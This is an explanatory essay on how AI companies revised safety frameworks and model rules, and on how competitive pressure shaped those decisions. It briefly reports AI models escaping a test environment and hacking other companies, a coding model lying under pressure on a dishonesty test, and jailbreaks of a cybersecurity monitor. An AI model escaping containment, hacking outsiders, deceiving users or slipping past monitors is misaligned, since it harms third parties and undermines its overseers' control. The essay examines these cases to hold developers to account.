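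The February document was mainly a defence of a value, but it also cited competition. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes a passage warning that developers who restrict their models too much will be less competitive. OpenAI was at least open about this consideration, so a critic who finds a commercial motive behind such a loosening has not exposed a secret.

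In March 2025, OpenAI loosened its rules on images when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in a public post that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm. It began to allow images of public figures, who could opt out, and hateful symbols in educational or cultural settings. Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create. She also thought some old refusals had been mildly insulting, such as refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied there was something wrong with being heavy.

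Neither Jang nor the February Spec had to claim that a known harm had gone away, so their case was easier to defend than Altman's but harder to check. Still, the image policy relied on the factual premise that OpenAI could stop the dangerous uses while allowing the rest, and that premise could be wrong. AFP recalls the global condemnation of xAI after people used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. An opt-out is also weak protection for public figures who don't know it exists.

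OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values in the Model Spec of October 29, 2026. Two of them, harm minimisation and human agency, correspond to the two sides of this argument, and the others are faithfulness to human intent, honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and that facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them. OpenAI can therefore choose whether a limit on adult content is a boundary that no user can lift or a default that an adult can change.

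The revision appears to have changed little about limits in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the overall approach similar. According to passages he quotes that are relevant to emotional reliance, the model should point out consequences a user may have overlooked and help the user reflect, but not act as though the user had already made the wiser choice. This is close to treating adults as adults, with a warning attached. It works better for people who can reflect than for people whose judgement is impaired.

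Mowshowitz did find one loosening. The rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to bind everyone, but users can now override it. He regrets the change, though he relays an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Outsiders can see the change because OpenAI recorded it in a changelog, but the one-line entry he quotes gives no reason for it.

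## Safety frameworks rewritten by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both brought up competition themselves when they rewrote their safety frameworks, whereas critics of a loosened filter usually have to infer that it played a part. OpenAI's new version lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its implied promise to pause. The dispute is therefore about whether competition is a good reason for the changes.

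### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

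In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It set four conditions for doing so, each of which it could document for outsiders.

| OpenAI's condition | What would document it |
|---|---|
| It rigorously confirms that the risk has actually changed | Tests of the rival's model and of the safeguards around it |
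| It publicly acknowledges the adjustment | A dated notice naming the safeguard and the rival's system |
| It assesses that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise | A written estimate, including how large a rise would be meaningful |
| It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's | Results for both companies' safeguards under the same attacks |

A developer that published all four documents would have largely justified a loosening. OpenAI has promised less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reprints the full clause, which commits OpenAI to acknowledge the change and to share information supporting its claim, apparently the claim that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. OpenAI did not promise to publish its tests of the rival's model or its estimate of the overall risk. The clause also covers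 systems that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders could hardly test.

Critics, including Max Tegmark, objected to the clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). But there is a real argument for it, which the invented filter from earlier helps to show. Lowering the filter's bar was a mistake because the five extra harms, each counted as equal to 10,000 wrongful blocks, outweighed the 42,500 blocks it avoided. But if slightly more than 15% of that extra harm would have happened anyway, because attackers could get equally good help from a rival, lowering the bar would be right. A fairly modest claim about rivals can therefore reverse the decision, so it matters a great deal whether the claim is true.

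### Checking a claim about rivals

In a policy brief for GovAI, Williams and Dreksler find that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, when discussing risk in their frameworks. They note how unusual this is. An aviation company, for example, would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

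They divide the check into three steps. First, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, which is hard even with its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, the developer may have only published claims to go on, and these can exaggerate performance or come from tests that aren't comparable. Overestimating the rival's model would give the developer a false reason to relax its own safeguards. Companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations, which could make this step easier, but the rival would have to agree to take part.

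Next, the developer has to establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some of their safeguards confidential, and questioning a model doesn't reveal every safeguard. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. The developer could underestimate the rival's protections, and competitive pressure makes that mistake more tempting.

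Finally, the developer has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this depends on whether attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Attackers may use a famous model because they have never heard of a more dangerous one. If so, a company with as many users as OpenAI could add a lot of risk by lowering its safeguards to match an obscure rival's.

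For other kinds of harm, a rival's carelessness hardly justifies loosening a safeguard. If one chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, a second that does the same will harm more people, because it reaches different users. (OpenAI's clause applies only to the severe risks its framework tracks, so it couldn't have justified the mental-health changes.) Similarly, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2%.

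Even if each company correctly judges that its own change adds little risk, the changes together can add a lot. Suppose each company considers a 5% rise in total risk not meaningful. If six companies each make one such change, total risk rises by about 34%. After three rounds, it is about 2.4 times what it was. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this somewhat by requiring the company to remain more protective than the rival it cites, but the least careful developer still determines how far everyone else can go.

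It isn't clear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. The company promised to acknowledge any use publicly, and no acknowledgement is known, which suggests that it hasn't, provided it has kept the promise. In its May 2026 announcement of a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and mentioned no change to the clause.

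### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic had a clause about rivals before OpenAI did. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act.

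An escape clause in a footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out. Yet on its opening page, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Someone who read only that page would reasonably have expected Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide those protections.

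Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed that implied commitment on February 24, 2026. Many of the terms rely on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the sets of protections Anthropic requires for increasingly capable models. ASL-3, which is already in force, is aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections are not ready | Anthropic implies that it will pause, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
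| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic promises to keep them whatever rivals do |
| Protection of model weights from theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Protections for future models | Described for two levels ahead | Described for the next level only |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

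(Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's filters.)

Anthropic's promise to keep ASL-3 protections is relevant to the biology filter it narrowed in August 2026. The promise requires classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's very wide filter a long way and still meet that requirement, but without a figure for missed requests, outsiders can't check whether the company kept the promise.

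Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model able to transform AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their protections. If just one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

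These promises reverse the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong requirements and could lower them if it found that a rival was being careless. Under the new one, it starts with weaker requirements and raises them if it finds that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. The three steps that Williams and colleagues describe are hard under either policy, but when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, the default is now the weaker requirements instead of the stronger ones.

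The new documents give outsiders more to read. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies partly on marginal risk while considering the industry's total risk high, it also has to set out what it knows about competitors and how that affected its assessment. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report, but when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its mission. This procedure is in some ways more demanding than OpenAI's, since Anthropic has to write down its comparison with rivals and get approval from people outside its management.

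The Roadmap lists public safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", but the company reports its progress and some of the goals are substantial. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders to attack its biological weapons classifiers, and it judged the system against the bounty results from April 20 to September 11. That period includes the August change to Fable 5's filter, so Anthropic may already have results from attacks before and after the change. Other goals are easier to meet. By April, Anthropic had achieved its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, and it replaced this with more detailed goals for the projects.

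Williams and Freund found that Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories, along with references to cyber operations, and that Anthropic didn't explain the removals in the new policy. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to be catastrophic. That would be a factual reason for the change, but readers have to guess whether it was Anthropic's reason.

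### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, and some of the revisions made it stricter. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company also has to disclose when it has redacted part of a public report. But it now guarantees a fully unredacted copy to only about 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's reason is that some information is too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

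Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable groups make something far more destructive than Covid-19. Since version 3.3, the model has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as Covid-19. The new threshold requires more of the model but covers less destructive weapons, so it's hard to tell whether the change is a loosening overall. Anthropic said the new threshold better matches the threat it is worried about. It also suggested comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is a good way to prevent the gradual build-up of risk that Williams and colleagues warn about, because the baseline won't rise as rivals release stronger models.

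The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to settle. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI as a whole, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

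Other promises depend on these definitions. A model that crosses the research threshold can trigger mandatory outside review and both promises to delay. If Anthropic defines the threshold more narrowly, those promises apply less often, even if their wording stays the same.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy was badly designed, not that AI had become less dangerous. He helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, and he says their main aims were to push companies to work harder on safety, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never one of those main aims.

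In Karnofsky's view, the first aim worked when a goal was difficult but achievable. Anthropic's researchers prioritized its filters against biological weapons largely because the policy required strong protection from jailbreaks. But the goals for later models implied protecting model weights from the most capable governments, possibly within two years, and he saw no realistic way to do that without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Employees could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic gives a similar reason, citing a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible".

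Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old rules put enormous pressure on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its protections were on track. If the company had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to slow down or pause unilaterally, which would have badly hurt the company. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he felt it and wanted to remove it.

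The old promise was supposed to be a safeguard, but a rule that attaches severe consequences to bad news can make people less likely to report it. A company with a weaker rule and honest reports could be safer than one that has a strict rule but habitually finds that its models fall just short of the threshold.

Events shortly before the rewrite make the concern more plausible. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. A critic could see this as Anthropic removing a rule just as it was about to apply. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic had already published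 a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, although the old policy didn't yet require one.

Still, the pressure Karnofsky describes doesn't prove that Anthropic had to drop the rule. A tax on declared income gives people a reason to declare less, but governments usually respond with audits rather than by abolishing the tax. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and asked outsiders to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's answer is that outside review is important but experimental, and that Anthropic is still looking for reviewers who are both expert and independent. That is a reasonable excuse for delaying outside review, but a weaker one for dropping the consequences.

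The new policy doesn't entirely remove the incentive either. Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable and that its own redactions to the report are significant. Marginal-risk arguments need extra approval only if Anthropic decides that the industry's total risk is high. These consequences are much milder than a pause, so the incentive should be weaker.

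Karnofsky also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone might make things worse. He thinks some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and that the public might dismiss it as alarmism because the evidence of danger is unclear. He doesn't rule out supporting a future pause, but he objects to promising one in advance because nobody can say precisely when it would help.

### A promise that others relied on

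Many people saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this some indirect support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't mention the promise to pause, but it was among Anthropic's best-known practices.

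Anthropic's defenders can only partly answer the complaint by replying that the promise always had an escape clause and that the company never went ahead with a model the policy would have stopped. Suppose an employer promises generous redundancy pay, then withdraws the promise a year before it expects to cut jobs. It has never refused anyone a payment, but employees who took lower wages because of the promise have still lost something. Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. He says people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

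Critics also ask what such a policy is worth if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, so no single manager can make one alone. Karnofsky adds that his revision took a year of effort, and that "revise anytime" is therefore a poor description. But all of that friction comes from inside the company. No outsider can veto a change, and a promise to pause is most useful when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the company has most reason to revise it. (Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so changing this policy doesn't free it from those.)

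Karnofsky replies that any company would abandon an unreasonable promise once it became burdensome enough, so it is better to admit this early. He may be right about how companies behave, but then outsiders should also give less weight to the remaining promises in version 3.0, including the two to delay development. They might reasonably give more weight to the ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic has already put those in place and shown that it can sustain them.

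Williams and Freund's first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", mainly because they thought that losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. After studying it more closely, they took a more positive view. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

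Despite their approval, they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that companies cannot solve the problem separately. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would burden Anthropic far less than a pause, so competition doesn't explain why it left them out.

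### The delay in November

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic chose to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release rather than in training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

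The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic could still slow down without a rule requiring it, a freedom the company had stated explicitly in version 3.1. But it also shows how much now depends on Anthropic's own judgement. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that the company could extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have asked whether Anthropic had met a published requirement, which is much easier to check than whether the company is satisfied with its own progress.

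Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react very differently to a year-long pause. But the rise is some evidence that one company can afford a short delay, even with strong competitors. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he thinks the industry should slow down.

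### What Anthropic's reasons rest on

OpenAI's four conditions are a useful test of Anthropic's rewrite, although Anthropic never adopted them and was weakening future requirements rather than safeguards already in use. Anthropic easily meets the condition on public acknowledgement, because it published the old and new policies and its reasons for the change. Karnofsky added a long account of the arguments on both sides.

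Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is much weaker on confirming that the risk has changed. Anthropic's main worry is that it might pause while less careful developers go ahead, and it writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Preparing for something it considered likely can be sensible, but Anthropic had no completed event to document, which OpenAI would need before using its clause.

Anthropic also did not offer an estimate showing that overall risk would be no higher under the new policy. It argues that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and the least careful developers would set the pace. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which could increase the danger. Comparing these effects would require estimating how much Anthropic's research reduces risk, how much its presence speeds up its rivals, and how they would respond to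 a pause. Karnofsky has opinions about how rivals would respond, but neither he nor the company gives figures for any of the three.

Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but it firmly commits to matching competitors only when it has strong evidence about what they are doing.

Some of Anthropic's reasons rest on experience. Employees found the higher security goals unworkable, and Karnofsky saw how the thresholds affected discussions inside the company. These facts concern the quality of the safeguard and could justify replacing it, but they don't show that the danger has fallen. In the February announcement, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use quick tests of biological knowledge to argue strongly that a model's risks were low, though the tests couldn't show that the risks were high either. It could still make that argument when it first promised not to deploy dangerous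 models without adequate protections.

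## How pressure shapes a safety decision, and what signs it leaves

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote openly about competition when they revised their frameworks. More often, pressure affects a decision without being mentioned, at a point where a rule or test leaves room for judgement. A company with a release date, a strong rival and an unclear rule has a reason to settle the doubt in favour of releasing. Its staff can do this without faking a result, and they may not notice that they are doing it. In each of the disputes below, the developer gave an explanation that an honest company might also have given.

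### Rereading a rule at release

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment if the company uses the model widely internally. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it can do. OpenAI was monitoring internal use, but only after the fact. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against these risks.

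The card then explains why OpenAI thought it didn't need the safeguards. The company had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which a new California law, SB 53, required it to follow. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that indirect tests and its internal experts both indicated that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

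The text mostly favours the critics. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the required safeguards in a column that sets no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, and they give OpenAI's reading some support because the harm described there needs both abilities. But a separate table already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area. If the cybersecurity rule meant the same thing, it would add very little. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it intended.

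OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is more revealing than the wording. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability in cybersecurity, but assumed so as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked it. OpenAI could take the cybersecurity precaution and still release the model on time. A similar precaution about autonomy would have required safeguards that it hadn't finished building, and Nolan describes the model as part of the company's effort to regain the lead in AI coding. The indirect evidence may have been clear enough to justify the difference, but OpenAI relied on it only because it had nothing better.

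The question returned in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). These were later models, so the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it does show how quickly that condition, which OpenAI had no good way to test, became important. The Midas Project had argued that even if the rule's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. A clarification would have been much easier to believe if OpenAI had made it before any release depended on it.

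### Ruling a model out of scope

In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually definite limit. It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test in which a model answers a question asked neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. About a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

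xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the figure and says that it raises no serious concerns, because the company built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet the same card says that people can use it as a general chat model, and gives this as the reason for running the test. The card also suggests that safety training may have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer anything not clearly malicious. If so, an effort to avoid over-refusal may have made the model less honest.

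In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking, Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it chats. xAI could have made a better argument. The model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous ability that xAI measured, and a weaker model can probably do less damage whether or not it lies.

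The limit may also have been a bad one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and that 50% would be far too lenient even if it did. If xAI agreed, it could have replaced the limit and explained why. Instead, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, repeats the limit word for word and makes no exception for coding models. The exception appears only in the card for the model that exceeded the limit. According to Gallagher, xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%, just inside the limit, but that pass means little if the company can exempt a model that fails.

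### Relying on an older model's tests

On February 12, 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a new risk assessment when an updated model shows "a material increase in performance", because the old reasons for accepting the model's risks may no longer hold. Google published no safety results with the upgrade.

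When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model applied. In a second reply, the spokesperson added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its initial statement and settled on the position that the improvement didn't technically trigger the framework's requirements.

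A higher score on puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more dangerous. Google also plans for improvements between tests with what it calls a safety buffer. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, and if a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next scheduled test will reach the dangerous level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the buffer could not cover that risk. Google also had a precedent for reviewing Deep Think separately. The model card for an earlier Deep Think included a full review, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

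A week after the upgrade, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model reached none of the dangerous levels. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers accounted for the cost of running it. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think already ran on this new model. If so, the public used the model for seven days before seeing any safety results for it.

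The results support Google's decision, but they don't show whether Google had them when it made the decision. If Google didn't have them yet, it was lucky, and the harmless outcome is weak evidence of how it will handle the next upgrade. Otherwise, it merely published late. The card gives only the month of the results, and exact test dates would have answered the question.

### Shortening the time for testing

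A deadline can weaken the evidence by shortening testing, even if no one reinterprets a rule. Suppose testers send 100 independent attacks a day and none succeeds. By the 3/n rule, after 30 days the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%, and after three days it could be as high as 1%. In both cases the developer can truthfully write that its testers found no successful attack.

OpenAI says in its framework that it releases better models more often than before, so it wants automated evaluations that can keep up, and occasional deeper studies to check that the automated ones work. Automation makes sense because an automated test can cover many more cases in a day than a person can. But the pace of releases, which is partly a commercial choice, then helps determine how long each test can take. A model released between two deeper studies gets only the automated tests.

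A schedule can also affect what a company does with bad results. Gallagher complains generally that commitments seem to give way whenever they conflict with shipping a model, and the testing of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards shows how hard that is to judge. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity answers. They found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests, or one for about every 230 hours. OpenAI decided that these did not justify delaying the release and that it would fix them afterwards. It argued that the hours showed how much effort an attacker would need, and that its other safeguards, such as banning accounts, would catch people who got past the monitor.

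The same system card reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak needed up to 200 attempts per request and worked on about 78% of requests, so an attacker using it might well attract attention. But an expert needed far less time than OpenAI's average suggests. Another limitation is that testers spent the 1,375 hours testing the monitor with earlier models, though OpenAI thought the new model was unlikely to change the results much.

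OpenAI may have been right that the remaining layers were enough. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have fixed the jailbreaks first with another month, because they don't know the original schedule. A developer could make this route much easier to check by announcing the planned length of testing in advance and recording any cut to it.

### How much a sign says about motive

None of these disputes proves a motive, but some signs are more informative than others. How informative a sign is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if pressure drove the loosening divided by the probability of seeing it if evidence did. A ratio above 1 favors pressure, a ratio below 1 favors evidence, and a ratio close to 1 barely helps to tell them apart. Here are two examples with invented numbers.

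| Sign | Probability if pressure drove the change | Probability if evidence drove it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loosening comes soon after a rival's launch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The loosening meets a criterion that the developer published in advance and outsiders tested | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Timing, which critics often cite, is weak evidence of competitive pressure because rivals launch models so often that many loosenings will follow a launch by coincidence. It is much more informative to know whether the developer met a standard that it set beforehand and let others check, because a developer giving in to pressure will seldom happen to meet one.

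Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios combines the signs. Someone who starts with even odds gets 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, or odds of 0.3 to 1 that pressure drove the change. That is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, compared with 60% from the timing alone.

A missing criterion is also a sign of pressure. In the same example, 90% of pressure-driven loosenings and 50% of evidence-driven ones don't meet such a criterion, a ratio of 1.8. Combined with a rival's recent launch, this raises the chance of pressure to about 73%. With that 50% rate, many honest developers would also be suspected, but they could avoid this with little effort by publishing a criterion.

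People who start with different views will still disagree. A critic who starts out 80% confident that the safeguard was loosened under pressure ends at about 55% after seeing both signs in the table, while a supporter who starts at 20% ends at about 7%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, given the motive, and often they aren't. Suppose a rival launches a model, customers leave for it, and the developer's sales staff complain. A critic who counts these as three separate signs, each with a ratio of 1.5, gets 77% for pressure. But if the second and third nearly always follow from the first, they add almost nothing, and the right answer is close to 60%. Dependence can also make a sign stronger. A developer rushing to respond to a rival may have no time to arrange outside tests, so meeting the criterion soon after a rival's launch could be better evidence in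 the developer's favour than the table suggests.

The same reasoning helps with the real disputes, even without numbers. OpenAI discovered that its rule was ambiguous just when the rule became inconvenient, but this timing is weaker evidence of pressure than it appears. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to trigger the rule, so an honest company would also have had its first reason to read it closely that month. xAI's behaviour is harder to explain innocently. A company that sincerely believed its honesty limit didn't apply to coding models would probably have said so when it reissued the framework four months later.

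The number of such disputes doesn't show that developers always read rules in their own favour, because watchdogs look for violations. A company rarely gets coverage for reading a rule against itself, as OpenAI did when it assumed High capability in cybersecurity. The count also depends on how much each company publishes. Critics could catch OpenAI and xAI because both had published the awkward facts in their model cards. After the Deep Think upgrade, Calvin wrote that it creates bad incentives if companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that do nothing get a free pass.

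### What past sacrifices show

Defenders of a company often point to what it has given up for safety. Such a sacrifice can be a costly signal, meaning an act that a company would be unlikely to choose if it didn't care about safety. But if a company interested only in profit would have made the same choice for some other reason, the choice isn't evidence of caring about safety, however much the company gave up.

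In October 2026 Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in public over what Anthropic's record shows. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, and Calvin thought the company's response to the criticism avoided the main issue. He listed nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's replies.

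| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it predates his call for the industry to slow down |
| The rewritten safety framework, without the commitment to pause; a separate and weaker framework for legal compliance | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
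| A letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration after Claude hacked outsiders; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. The company had supported California's SB 53, kept strict biology safeguards and delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models. It had refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, backed export controls and clashed with the US Department of War. He also cited an essay on AI policy, the company's long safety reports and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

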